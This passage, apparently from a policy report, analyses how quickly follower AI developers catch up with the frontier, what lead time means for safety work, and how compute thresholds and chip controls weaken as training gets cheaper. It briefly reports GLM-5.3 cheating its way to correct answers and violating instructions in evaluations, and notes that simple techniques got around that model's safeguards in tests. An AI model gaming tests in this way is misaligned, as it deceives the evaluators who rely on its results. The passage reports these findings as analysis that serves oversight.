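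Some of the apparent movement in the gap comes from the release cycle. Until a better open-weight model comes out, the backward-looking gap grows by one day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind a month later. If the next leading open-weight model arrives 100 days after that release, the gap will reach 164 days before it falls. People tend to measure the gap just after an impressive release, when it is smallest, so they can easily mistake an ordinary low point for a lasting change.

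There may also be a longer cycle in which leaders pull ahead with a new kind of model and followers narrow the gap once they learn how to build one. DeepSeek-R1 fits this pattern, since it came out four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models. But two or three such episodes aren't enough to show a regular cycle.

The gap in general capabilities looks roughly steady at about three to eight months, depending on the test, though it swings widely around each release. The gap in hacking has probably narrowed since 2025.

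Because the frontier has sped up, the capability gap can grow even if the time gap stays the same. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November. The record had been about 159 in late April, so the frontier rose at about twice its usual pace of 14 points a year. scaling01's trend line for Moonshot, fitted in July, rises by 13.8 points a year and wouldn't reach 174 until about December 2027, a year after Fable 5.2 came out. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI as it does on the Progress Index, it would score about 166, and at the same pace Moonshot would reach 174 by about May 2027.

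## The time a lead gives for safety work

Trailing developers currently reach a new level of general capability about three to eight months after the frontier does. The *preparation window*, which Pilz and colleagues call the critical period, is the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for a period that can start earlier, as soon as people can clearly forecast the capability. She includes this earlier time because governments can begin preparing before a dangerous model exists.

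### Five premises

The argument that a lead gives time for safety has five premises:

1. Leading developers reach dangerous capabilities before anyone else.
2. They notice these capabilities.
3. They restrict access, or warn people who can prepare.
4. Other developers take long enough to catch up.
5. People use the time to reduce the danger.

Leading developers usually reach dangerous abilities first because most of these abilities probably appear first in the most expensive general-purpose models. But a large budget doesn't guarantee a head start on specialized models that take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

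A new technique can also make existing models more dangerous. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's sudden success in finding bugs partly to more capable models and partly to better ways of steering and combining them. If attackers discovered such a technique for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, there would be no time for safety work before they could use it.

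Developers can also miss some of a model's abilities until it is in wide use, and malicious users may be among the first to find them. Careful testing makes this less likely. Leading companies now run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. These trials can give some warning before a model is fully capable. Toner cites OpenAI's statement that some of its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

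A company that notices a danger still has commercial reasons to sell the model, and its caution achieves less if a competitor doesn't share it. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. AISI saw some of its largest-ever jumps in hacking ability in two models that month, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. However, selling access to a closed model doesn't necessarily end the window, because the developer can still block requests and ban accounts. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. (They were testing their own employer's product against a competitor's.)

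Warning people has a cost too, since it also tells followers that the result is possible.

Whether a lead is long enough depends on how long defenses take to put in place. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later, but government testers found it clearly behind in hacking, so its release didn't refute Amodei. Even if his estimate was right, six months is plenty of time to update a browser but very little to replace a hospital's computers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open-sourcing dangerous capabilities, points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

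The last premise may be the easiest to take for granted. Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies may have little incentive to build defenses for everyone else, so governments may need to pay for them. Some defenses also need legal permission. An automated system that protects a network may need access to sensitive data and authority to act without human approval. One that protects people from manipulation may need to read their private messages. Agreeing on rules for such systems could easily take longer than the lead lasts.

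### A pause spends the lead

A leader can help society prepare without slowing down, by giving defenders access to its newest model while it trains the next one. It can also use its lead to slow down and work on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, but this shrinks the lead. If its followers keep going, a developer that is six months ahead and stops for four months will be only two months ahead when it starts again.

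A pause at the frontier doesn't stop catch-up, because the follower is trying to match a model that already exists. In the earlier formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a catch-up gain of 10× a year takes one year to match the leader's model, whatever the leader does during that year. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about a developer that correctly judges its new model uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it. The cost of building such a model keeps falling, so someone else may eventually build one.

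Once followers catch up with a leader that has paused, they can no longer advance by copying its methods or distilling its models. They have to find frontier gains themselves, which will probably slow them down. A pause that outlasts the lead therefore leads to a close race at first, and the follower won't necessarily pull far ahead. Keeping a model private during the pause may also slow followers a little, since they can't train on its answers.

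Moving some compute to alignment research costs much less of the lead than stopping. As a rough example, take the earlier estimates that frontier training compute grows 5× a year and that better methods add another 6×. Effective compute then grows about 30-fold a year. If the leader moves a fifth of its training compute to alignment work and keeps it there, its frontier runs shrink to 80% of their planned size. The resulting delay is

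delay = ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln(30) = 0.066 years

or about 24 days. Moving half of the compute would cost about two and a half months. The leader pays this cost only once, because the share stays constant while the total keeps growing.

The developer would lose more of its lead if alignment work also took researchers and experiments away from the search for better methods, since that would slow its efficiency growth. Alignment research also doesn't always need more compute. If a problem takes a year of human thought, diverting half the chips won't solve it in three months. But when compute is the constraint, even a short lead can allow a lot of safety work.

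The value of a lead also depends on what the safety research produces. If the leader finds a way to make powerful models controllable with little loss of speed or capability, and publishes it, followers can use it too. If the method makes models much slower or less capable, a careless follower will probably skip it, and the leader will have used its lead to make only its own model safe.

### Faster progress and longer windows

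A leader can lengthen the window by advancing faster, but this also makes the danger arrive sooner. In an invented example, a dangerous ability appears at 100 points on some index. The leader is at 80 and the follower at 75, and both gain 10 points a year. The table shows what happens if the leader doubles its pace.

| | Leader reaches 100 | Follower reaches 100 | Preparation window |
|---|---|---|---|
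| Both keep their old pace | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |
| The follower copies the speedup six months later | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |

When only the leader speeds up, the window triples because the leader gets the ability a year earlier. The ability still spreads to others in month 30. Defenders get an extra year to test their systems against a real model instead of a forecast, but theft of the model, misuse by insiders and loss of control over it also become possible a year sooner.

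If the follower copies whatever made the leader faster, the window doesn't get longer and the ability spreads a year earlier. Racing ahead to gain preparation time therefore makes sense only if the leader can keep its methods secret and defenders can do much more with the model than without it.

### Adapting to a capability or preventing its spread

Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. To keep models that could enable catastrophic attacks away from terrorists and other malicious groups, they propose tracking advanced chips, securing the weights of dangerous models, and building in safeguards that make a model less useful for attacks.

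The case for prevention is that some groups would carry out a mass attack if they could, society currently has no reliable way to stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. If defenses have to work every time, it seems safer to keep the capability from spreading at all.

Toner accepts nearly all of this but not the conclusion, because of catch-up gains. Policies can target the frontier, which always needs the largest computing clusters, or a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a virus. Catch-up gains keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a fixed level. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would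 become more invasive and less effective.

Controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, international inspections and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The paper argues that enforcement was at least somewhat feasible because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for frontier models, but a much weaker one for a capability that will soon run on a gaming computer.

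Toner would use the buffer to build defenses. Against hacking, that could mean training the operators of power grids and other critical systems, putting the best models into widely used security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, it could mean stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for new diseases, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples.

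Jamie Bernardi and colleagues make a broader case for preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Most AI safety policy is meant to change what AI systems can do or who can get them. Adaptation instead reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread. It can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or repair the damage. For example, a hospital might prepare for hacking by disconnecting old machines from the internet, installing security fixes, and keeping backups so that it can restore its records.

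The paper presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions. It uses *resilience* to mean society's general capacity to adapt. This capacity is useful when there is little time to adapt to a specific threat. For example, a hospital with good backups is better prepared for a new kind of attack even if nobody predicted it.

The two sides are closer than the title of Toner's essay suggests. Toner supports delaying open releases of dangerous capabilities by months or years, and objects mainly to preventing their spread indefinitely. Supporters of prevention can reply that defenses take years to build, so a delay of a few months may achieve little. Which side has the better case depends on the particular danger.

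Adaptation is stronger against hacking because engineers can change software, a single fix can protect every copy of a program, and a model that finds flaws can help repair them. The main weakness is old equipment that nobody updates.

For biological weapons, the case for prevention is stronger, because the human body can't be patched quickly. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Even when a cure exists, companies need time to test and manufacture it. Attacks can also be prevented without restricting AI models. An attacker needs physical materials, so companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers. Pilz and colleagues and Toner both favor such controls, which would still help after the AI capability had spread.

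Toner excludes loss of control from the argument for adaptation, since people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Prevention looks more promising for this risk because the first such systems will probably need the largest computing clusters, which governments can find. But this advantage lasts only until catch-up gains bring the same systems within reach of smaller developers. Pilz and colleagues think governments may need the power to halt specific kinds of research if a capability is uncontrollable or heavily favors attackers.

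Toner also admits that adaptation could fail if progress is very fast, because several new threats could arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and international conflict. Prevention would probably be difficult too, since governments would have to build strict controls in the same few years.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Hacking in 2026 was the first real test of the argument. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. The company expected other developers to reach the same level eventually, and wanted defenders to find flaws in important software before attackers could.

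Bobby Holley, chief technology officer of Mozilla's Firefox browser, said in a statement posted by Willison (2026) that the April release of Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of the model. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

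Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers have long had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. Browser makers therefore tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. If a model can find nearly every flaw, defenders who use it first could remove the attackers' advantage, and Holley wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

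That was optimistic, because The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported in November that a newer OpenAI model had helped find 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox. It's hard to tell whether the browser is running out of flaws, because the two searches may have differed in effort and in the parts of the code they covered. But one round of repairs clearly wasn't enough, and defenders may have to repeat the work with each stronger model.

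Firefox is also a favorable case, because one organization controls the code and most users get updates automatically. According to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software across all its participants. After a vulnerability is found, someone still has to confirm it, write a fix, release it and get it installed on every affected computer.

Meanwhile, the followers were catching up. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, so even a follower added a little to the time available for safety work. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. However, it was still six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's hacking index.

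Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, but violated its instructions in separate evaluations. A correct answer was therefore not always evidence of hacking skill.

Once a capability reaches open-weight models, using it may also be cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its 32-step simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though not all the cheaper models got as far. In September, the programmer jyn argued in *a year to fix security* that anyone with some savings could run a smaller version of GLM-5.3 day and night with almost no human involvement.

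By December, open-weight models were near the level that had alarmed people in April, and probably past it in some respects. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which looked stronger than GLM-5.3 in early hacking benchmarks. But the frontier had also advanced. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. The time to prepare for widely available Mythos-level hacking has mostly run out, but there is now a similar period to prepare for the abilities of these newer models.

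### When a fix gives attackers a clue

Firefox's code is public, so attackers can study a security fix to work out what flaw it repairs, then exploit that flaw against users who haven't yet received the update. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users is called the *patch gap*. Building an exploit in that time used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help.

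*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study that tested whether an open-weight model could do something similar. The team gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per version. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work.

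The attacks were harder to develop than the $1,000 figure suggests. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on October 27. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 in computing costs. Ament and colleagues don't claim that open-weight models favor attackers overall.

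The study does change how defenders should use the preparation window. Finding and fixing thousands of flaws is less useful if each published fix reveals the flaw to attackers weeks before users get the update. Mozilla and Google now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attempt took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then delivering them faster. A browser company can follow that advice more easily than a factory owner whose machines can't restart every week.

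### Whether the delay made a difference

In early October, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and there was little public evidence of major harm. Lambert thought an accidental release would have caused more attacks sooner, but not a completely new level of danger.

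A wave of serious vulnerabilities and attacks later that month led some security experts to call it "Black October". *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the wave to AI that found flaws and helped hackers exploit them. The most alarming flaw was in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They planned to deliver the fix before announcing the flaw, but the news got out more than six hours early. Keeping a flaw secret works poorly when a hint is enough for someone else to rediscover it. A company that had heard only that something was coming found the PHP flaw independently that night.

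Lambert (2026) revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and mostly stood by it, but was more nervous and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a long and expensive overhaul of the world's software. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November that government-backed hackers and criminal groups were increasingly using systems of several AI agents in real intrusions.

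These events don't show how much the restricted release helped. If little harm follows the spread of a capability, either the defenders used their time well or the danger was smaller than people feared. Comparing attacks on software that Glasswing participants had repaired with attacks on similar software they hadn't repaired would help separate the two explanations. There is good evidence both that some defenders used the time, since they repaired Firefox, and that the work was far from complete, since the PHP flaw was still present six months after Mythos Preview's announcement.

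### Concentrated power and racing

A policy that protects the leading developer's head start also protects its power. In *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a massive concentration of power. When access is restricted, a private company decides who gets protection first, and it is more likely to choose a large software maker than a small hospital or a government it distrusts. The company can also profit from the arrangement. jyn notes that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, both became paid products after their initial funding.

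Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated because many defenders can't adopt new tools as quickly as attackers can.

A short restriction on one dangerous ability concentrates much less power than permanent control over the best general-purpose models. A developer can also give more defenders access as the window runs out, and let outside researchers check its claims about the danger. These measures answer much of the objection to the Mythos Preview release. They do little about a company that uses its private models to stay ahead for years, since each new model could justify another restriction.

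The argument for a lead can also encourage racing, because every leading developer can use it. If the safest outcome is for the most careful company to be ahead, a company that believes it is the most careful has a reason to move faster. Its competitors then have a reason to move faster too, and each ends up with less time for safety work than if they had all slowed down. A close race also makes it harder to use a lead for safety work, since a company that is four months ahead can't pause for six months without expecting to fall behind.

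One reply is that some developer will lead in any case, and it's better if that developer is careful. This is a reasonable argument for a careful company to keep up, but a weaker one for speeding up the frontier, because the extra speed may bring the danger forward without lengthening the time a lead gives for safety work, as in the invented example.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat racing between countries as a separate problem from terrorism. Their answer to racing is deterrence, in which each country expects rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain overwhelming power through AI. This might discourage a country from racing for dominance, but it would also make a large lead dangerous to hold.

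If the leader and its followers coordinate a six-month pause, the leader gains six months for alignment work and keeps the same lead. This requires rivals to trust one another or check that everyone has paused. They may find it easier to start by cooperating against a threat they all face. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of a long-running unofficial dialogue between the United States and China explore whether the two countries could work together to stop non-state groups from misusing AI. Both governments could support that even while they compete for the lead.

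## Compute thresholds and chip controls as training gets cheaper

Governments have two ways to regulate training compute. A *compute threshold* gives a developer extra legal duties if training a model takes more than a set number of operations. *Chip controls* limit who can buy or rent the hardware. Catch-up gains weaken both, because reproducing an existing capability takes fewer operations, and so fewer chips, each year.

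### The thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act, as it currently appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model then counts as posing a "systemic risk", and its developer has to assess and reduce serious dangers. The Commission can also classify a model this way if it falls below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities or impact.

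California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European figure. California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents, according to KPMG. New York amended its law in March to follow California's closely, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Illinois's law, the newest of the three, puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

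| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | Publish safety protocols, report critical incidents |
| New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | Starts January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ FLOP | Starts January 1, 2027 | Similar, plus yearly independent audits for large developers |

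These laws identify which developers governments and the public should watch, and require those developers to explain what they are doing about the dangers. None of the laws forbids training a model above the threshold.

### How efficiency gains erode a threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took just over 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so all four laws cover it. If catch-up gains divide the compute needed by r each year, then after t years a developer needs

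compute needed = 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

The estimates of r described earlier run from about 3 to 20 and beyond, which makes an enormous difference within a few years:

| Yearly catch-up gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to fall below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 1 year |
| 20× | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.25 × 10²² | 9 months |

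The training compute needed for the capability falls below the American threshold almost at once because it started just above that threshold. If the capability had first appeared in a 10²⁷ FLOP model, the American threshold would have covered it for as long as the European one does in the table.

The last figure in the table, 1.25 × 10²² FLOP, is very little compute for a modern developer. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training runs at 40% of that speed, a single server with eight H100s could finish in about six weeks, and no regulator could realistically track everyone who has one server.

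By Epoch AI's estimates, training the original GPT-4 took about twice the European compute threshold, while training Moonshot's much more capable Kimi K2.5 took a bit more than half of it. Based on compute alone, the law would presume that GPT-4 poses a systemic risk but would not presume the same of Kimi K2.5.

### Whether to raise or lower the threshold

The opposite complaint about the European threshold is that it covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP distinguished the world's most advanced models in 2023, but it no longer does because developers' budgets have grown and chips have become cheaper.

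Both complaints are correct, because a threshold can serve either of the aims Toner distinguishes. A threshold meant to single out frontier models has to rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model with some fixed dangerous ability has to fall as catch-up gains reduce the compute that ability requires.

The two thresholds move apart quickly. Suppose a single threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP serves both purposes today, and frontier training compute grows 5× a year, which is Epoch AI's figure. In three years, the threshold for the frontier should be about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold for the fixed danger should be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if catch-up gains are 3× a year, or 10²³ FLOP if they are 10×. The two would then differ by a factor of at least 3,000, so a single threshold set between them would serve neither purpose well.

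Another problem with a falling threshold is that it covers more and more harmless models. Compute measures how much arithmetic went into training, so a lower threshold takes in inefficient models, older designs and models for ordinary business uses.

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that targets a fixed danger, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise one that targets the frontier, because it lets more developers train large models. Under the Act, thresholds should also "reflect the state of the art", which seems closer to targeting the frontier.

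Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal Commission note. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and the consolidated law of July 27 keeps the 2023 figure.

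Raising the threshold would make sense if the Commission used its power to designate individual models below it. The threshold could then rise with the compute used to train frontier models, while direct tests of capability identified dangerous models trained with less. But someone would have to test those models, and a regulator may not hear about a small developer's model until it is on the internet.

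### Thresholds as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024), the best-known defense of such thresholds, argues that regulators should use training compute only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Under this proposal, what a developer must do about a model's risks would then depend on tests of what the model can do and assessments of how people might misuse it.

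The case for compute thresholds rests on practical advantages. Training compute rises with capability, at least roughly, and because it is a number, a developer can tell whether the law applies. The developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it. Few other measures have all of these properties. A benchmark score, for example, is available only after training, and a developer could deliberately do badly on the test.

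Catch-up gains weaken this argument less than they weaken the idea of a fixed compute level above which models are dangerous. Most new general capabilities still appear first in very large training runs, so a government can use the filter to learn when the preparation window opens, though not when it has closed.

Distillation makes the filter less reliable, because a student model can inherit abilities from a teacher that took far more compute. If a teacher takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and distillation cuts the compute for a nearly equal student fourfold, the student takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the American threshold but above the European one. For a narrow skill, where the saving can be a hundredfold or more, the student would be below both.

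New York tried to cover distilled models. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, its original act defined a frontier model by very large-scale training or by distillation, while California's law relied mainly on the 10²⁶ threshold. Another approach is to add the teacher's compute to the student's. This works when a company distills its own model, since it knows both figures, but it works badly when the teacher belongs to a competitor that keeps its training compute secret, or when the student learned from several teachers. Adding the two figures could also cover a tiny model that trained on only a few thousand answers from a large one.

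Reasoning models cause a different difficulty, because a developer can train a model below the threshold and then get better results by letting it work longer on each question. The customer decides how much compute to spend on an answer, possibly long after the developer has reported its training compute. In the earlier comparison of an ordinary model with an equally capable reasoning model, a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover only the ordinary one.

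### What chip controls limit

Chip controls limit the size of the final training run, the experiments that developers use to find better methods, and how many copies of a finished model a company can run. Only the size of the final training run matters for a compute threshold.

The limit on training runs mostly affects frontier gains. A developer without a very large cluster can't train the largest models, and it benefits less from methods such as the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions could strongly affect advances that depend on large amounts of compute, but are unlikely to stop progress from methods that also help small runs.

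For catch-up, a control buys time. In the formula for a follower's lag, a control that halves the follower's compute doubles R, the leader's advantage. If the follower's compute is otherwise constant, this adds

extra lag in years = ln 2 ÷ ln r

The same government control delays the follower less when methods improve faster. At a catch-up gain of 3× a year, the follower needs an extra seven and a half months to match a given model, compared with three and a half months at 10× and less than three at 20×.

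Stopping a follower's *growth* in compute can have a larger effect. In the earlier table of lags, it lengthens the follower's wait from about 7 months to a year when catch-up gains are 10× a year.

The limit on running copies of a model is easy to overlook because it doesn't determine who can build one. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success* that Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions days after introducing Kimi K3 because demand was too high. The suspension doesn't prove that export controls caused a shortage, since any company can underestimate demand. But a company with few chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model, because the same chips can't do both at once.

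Chip controls are better suited to slowing a rival state or a large company than to preventing misuse by small groups. A country that wants to run a million copies of a model as researchers or hackers needs a great many chips, however cheap the training was, while a criminal group may need only one copy of an open-weight model.

### How much compute new methods take

If finding better methods takes a lot of compute, chip controls could slow catch-up gains as well as training runs. To test this idea, Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). He used the original paper on each innovation to estimate the total operations in all the paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on.

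The number of operations an experiment takes and the hardware speed it needs can be very different. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Developing ZeRO, a way of spreading a training run over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s, because its inventors had to show that it worked on many chips at once. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

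Barnett then asked which of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on the operations they could use or the hardware they could own. Capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Both caps are extremely strict by the standards of any AI company, and he concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks rival states already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research, so American export controls probably won't slow it much.

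Chip controls that cap compute can hold back the frontier even if they barely reduce the supply of new ideas. The Transformer, for example, took very little compute to invent, but most of its benefit came later, in training runs millions of times larger. Under a strict cap, researchers could still have invented it, but they couldn't have used it to build anything like GPT-4.

The study probably understates how much compute innovation takes. Papers report the experiments that worked and leave out many failures and later tests at larger scales. The study also omits closed developers' secret methods and everything after pre-training, including reasoning training. Counting innovations treats a minor adjustment as equal to the Transformer, so "half of the innovations" could mean far more or less than half of the progress. But researchers under a cap would probably waste less compute, so a cap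 might block fewer innovations than the count suggests.

Innovations also need more compute each year. Among those that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used rose by about 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware used rose by about 2.1×, faster than chips were getting cheaper. If this continues until 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might then slow progress, though 1,000 H100s is still only a tenth to a hundredth of the hardware behind the leading models of 2025.

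### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could rent them in another country. A U.S. rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, wants to treat remote access more like physical shipment. It says companies should not be able to get around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

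Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule legally controls the chips rather than the rental service. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The rule also covers data centers that change customers after receiving the chips.

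"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts as about 16,000 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s in one data center, or in several data centers that operate as one.

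At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the limit rules out frontier training at a single site. But they could train a model with Kimi K2.5's compute in about seven months. The limit on chips also weakens as training methods improve, just as a legal compute threshold does. If catch-up gains are 10× a year, the same chips could reach the capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today in 13 months with next year's methods, and in less than six weeks with those of the year after.

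It also leaves plenty of hardware for research. A company with 750 H100s has nearly a hundred times the capacity that would have been enough for half of the innovations in Barnett's study. The company might rent a similar amount at an unconnected site for other experiments or to serve customers.

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government fears that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if they meet certain conditions. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Much of the rule's effect is still to come and depends on how many licenses the government grants.

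Chinese developers seem to expect the rule to have a serious effect. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That forecast is for the worst case, and the rule still allows smaller rentals and licensed ones.

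A longer interval between releases increases the average lag, even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as before. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights. If every new model arrives two months behind and the next comes six months later, the gap grows from two months to eight and averages five. With a year between releases, it grows to fourteen months and averages eight. With fewer chips, new models are also less likely to come as close to the frontier.

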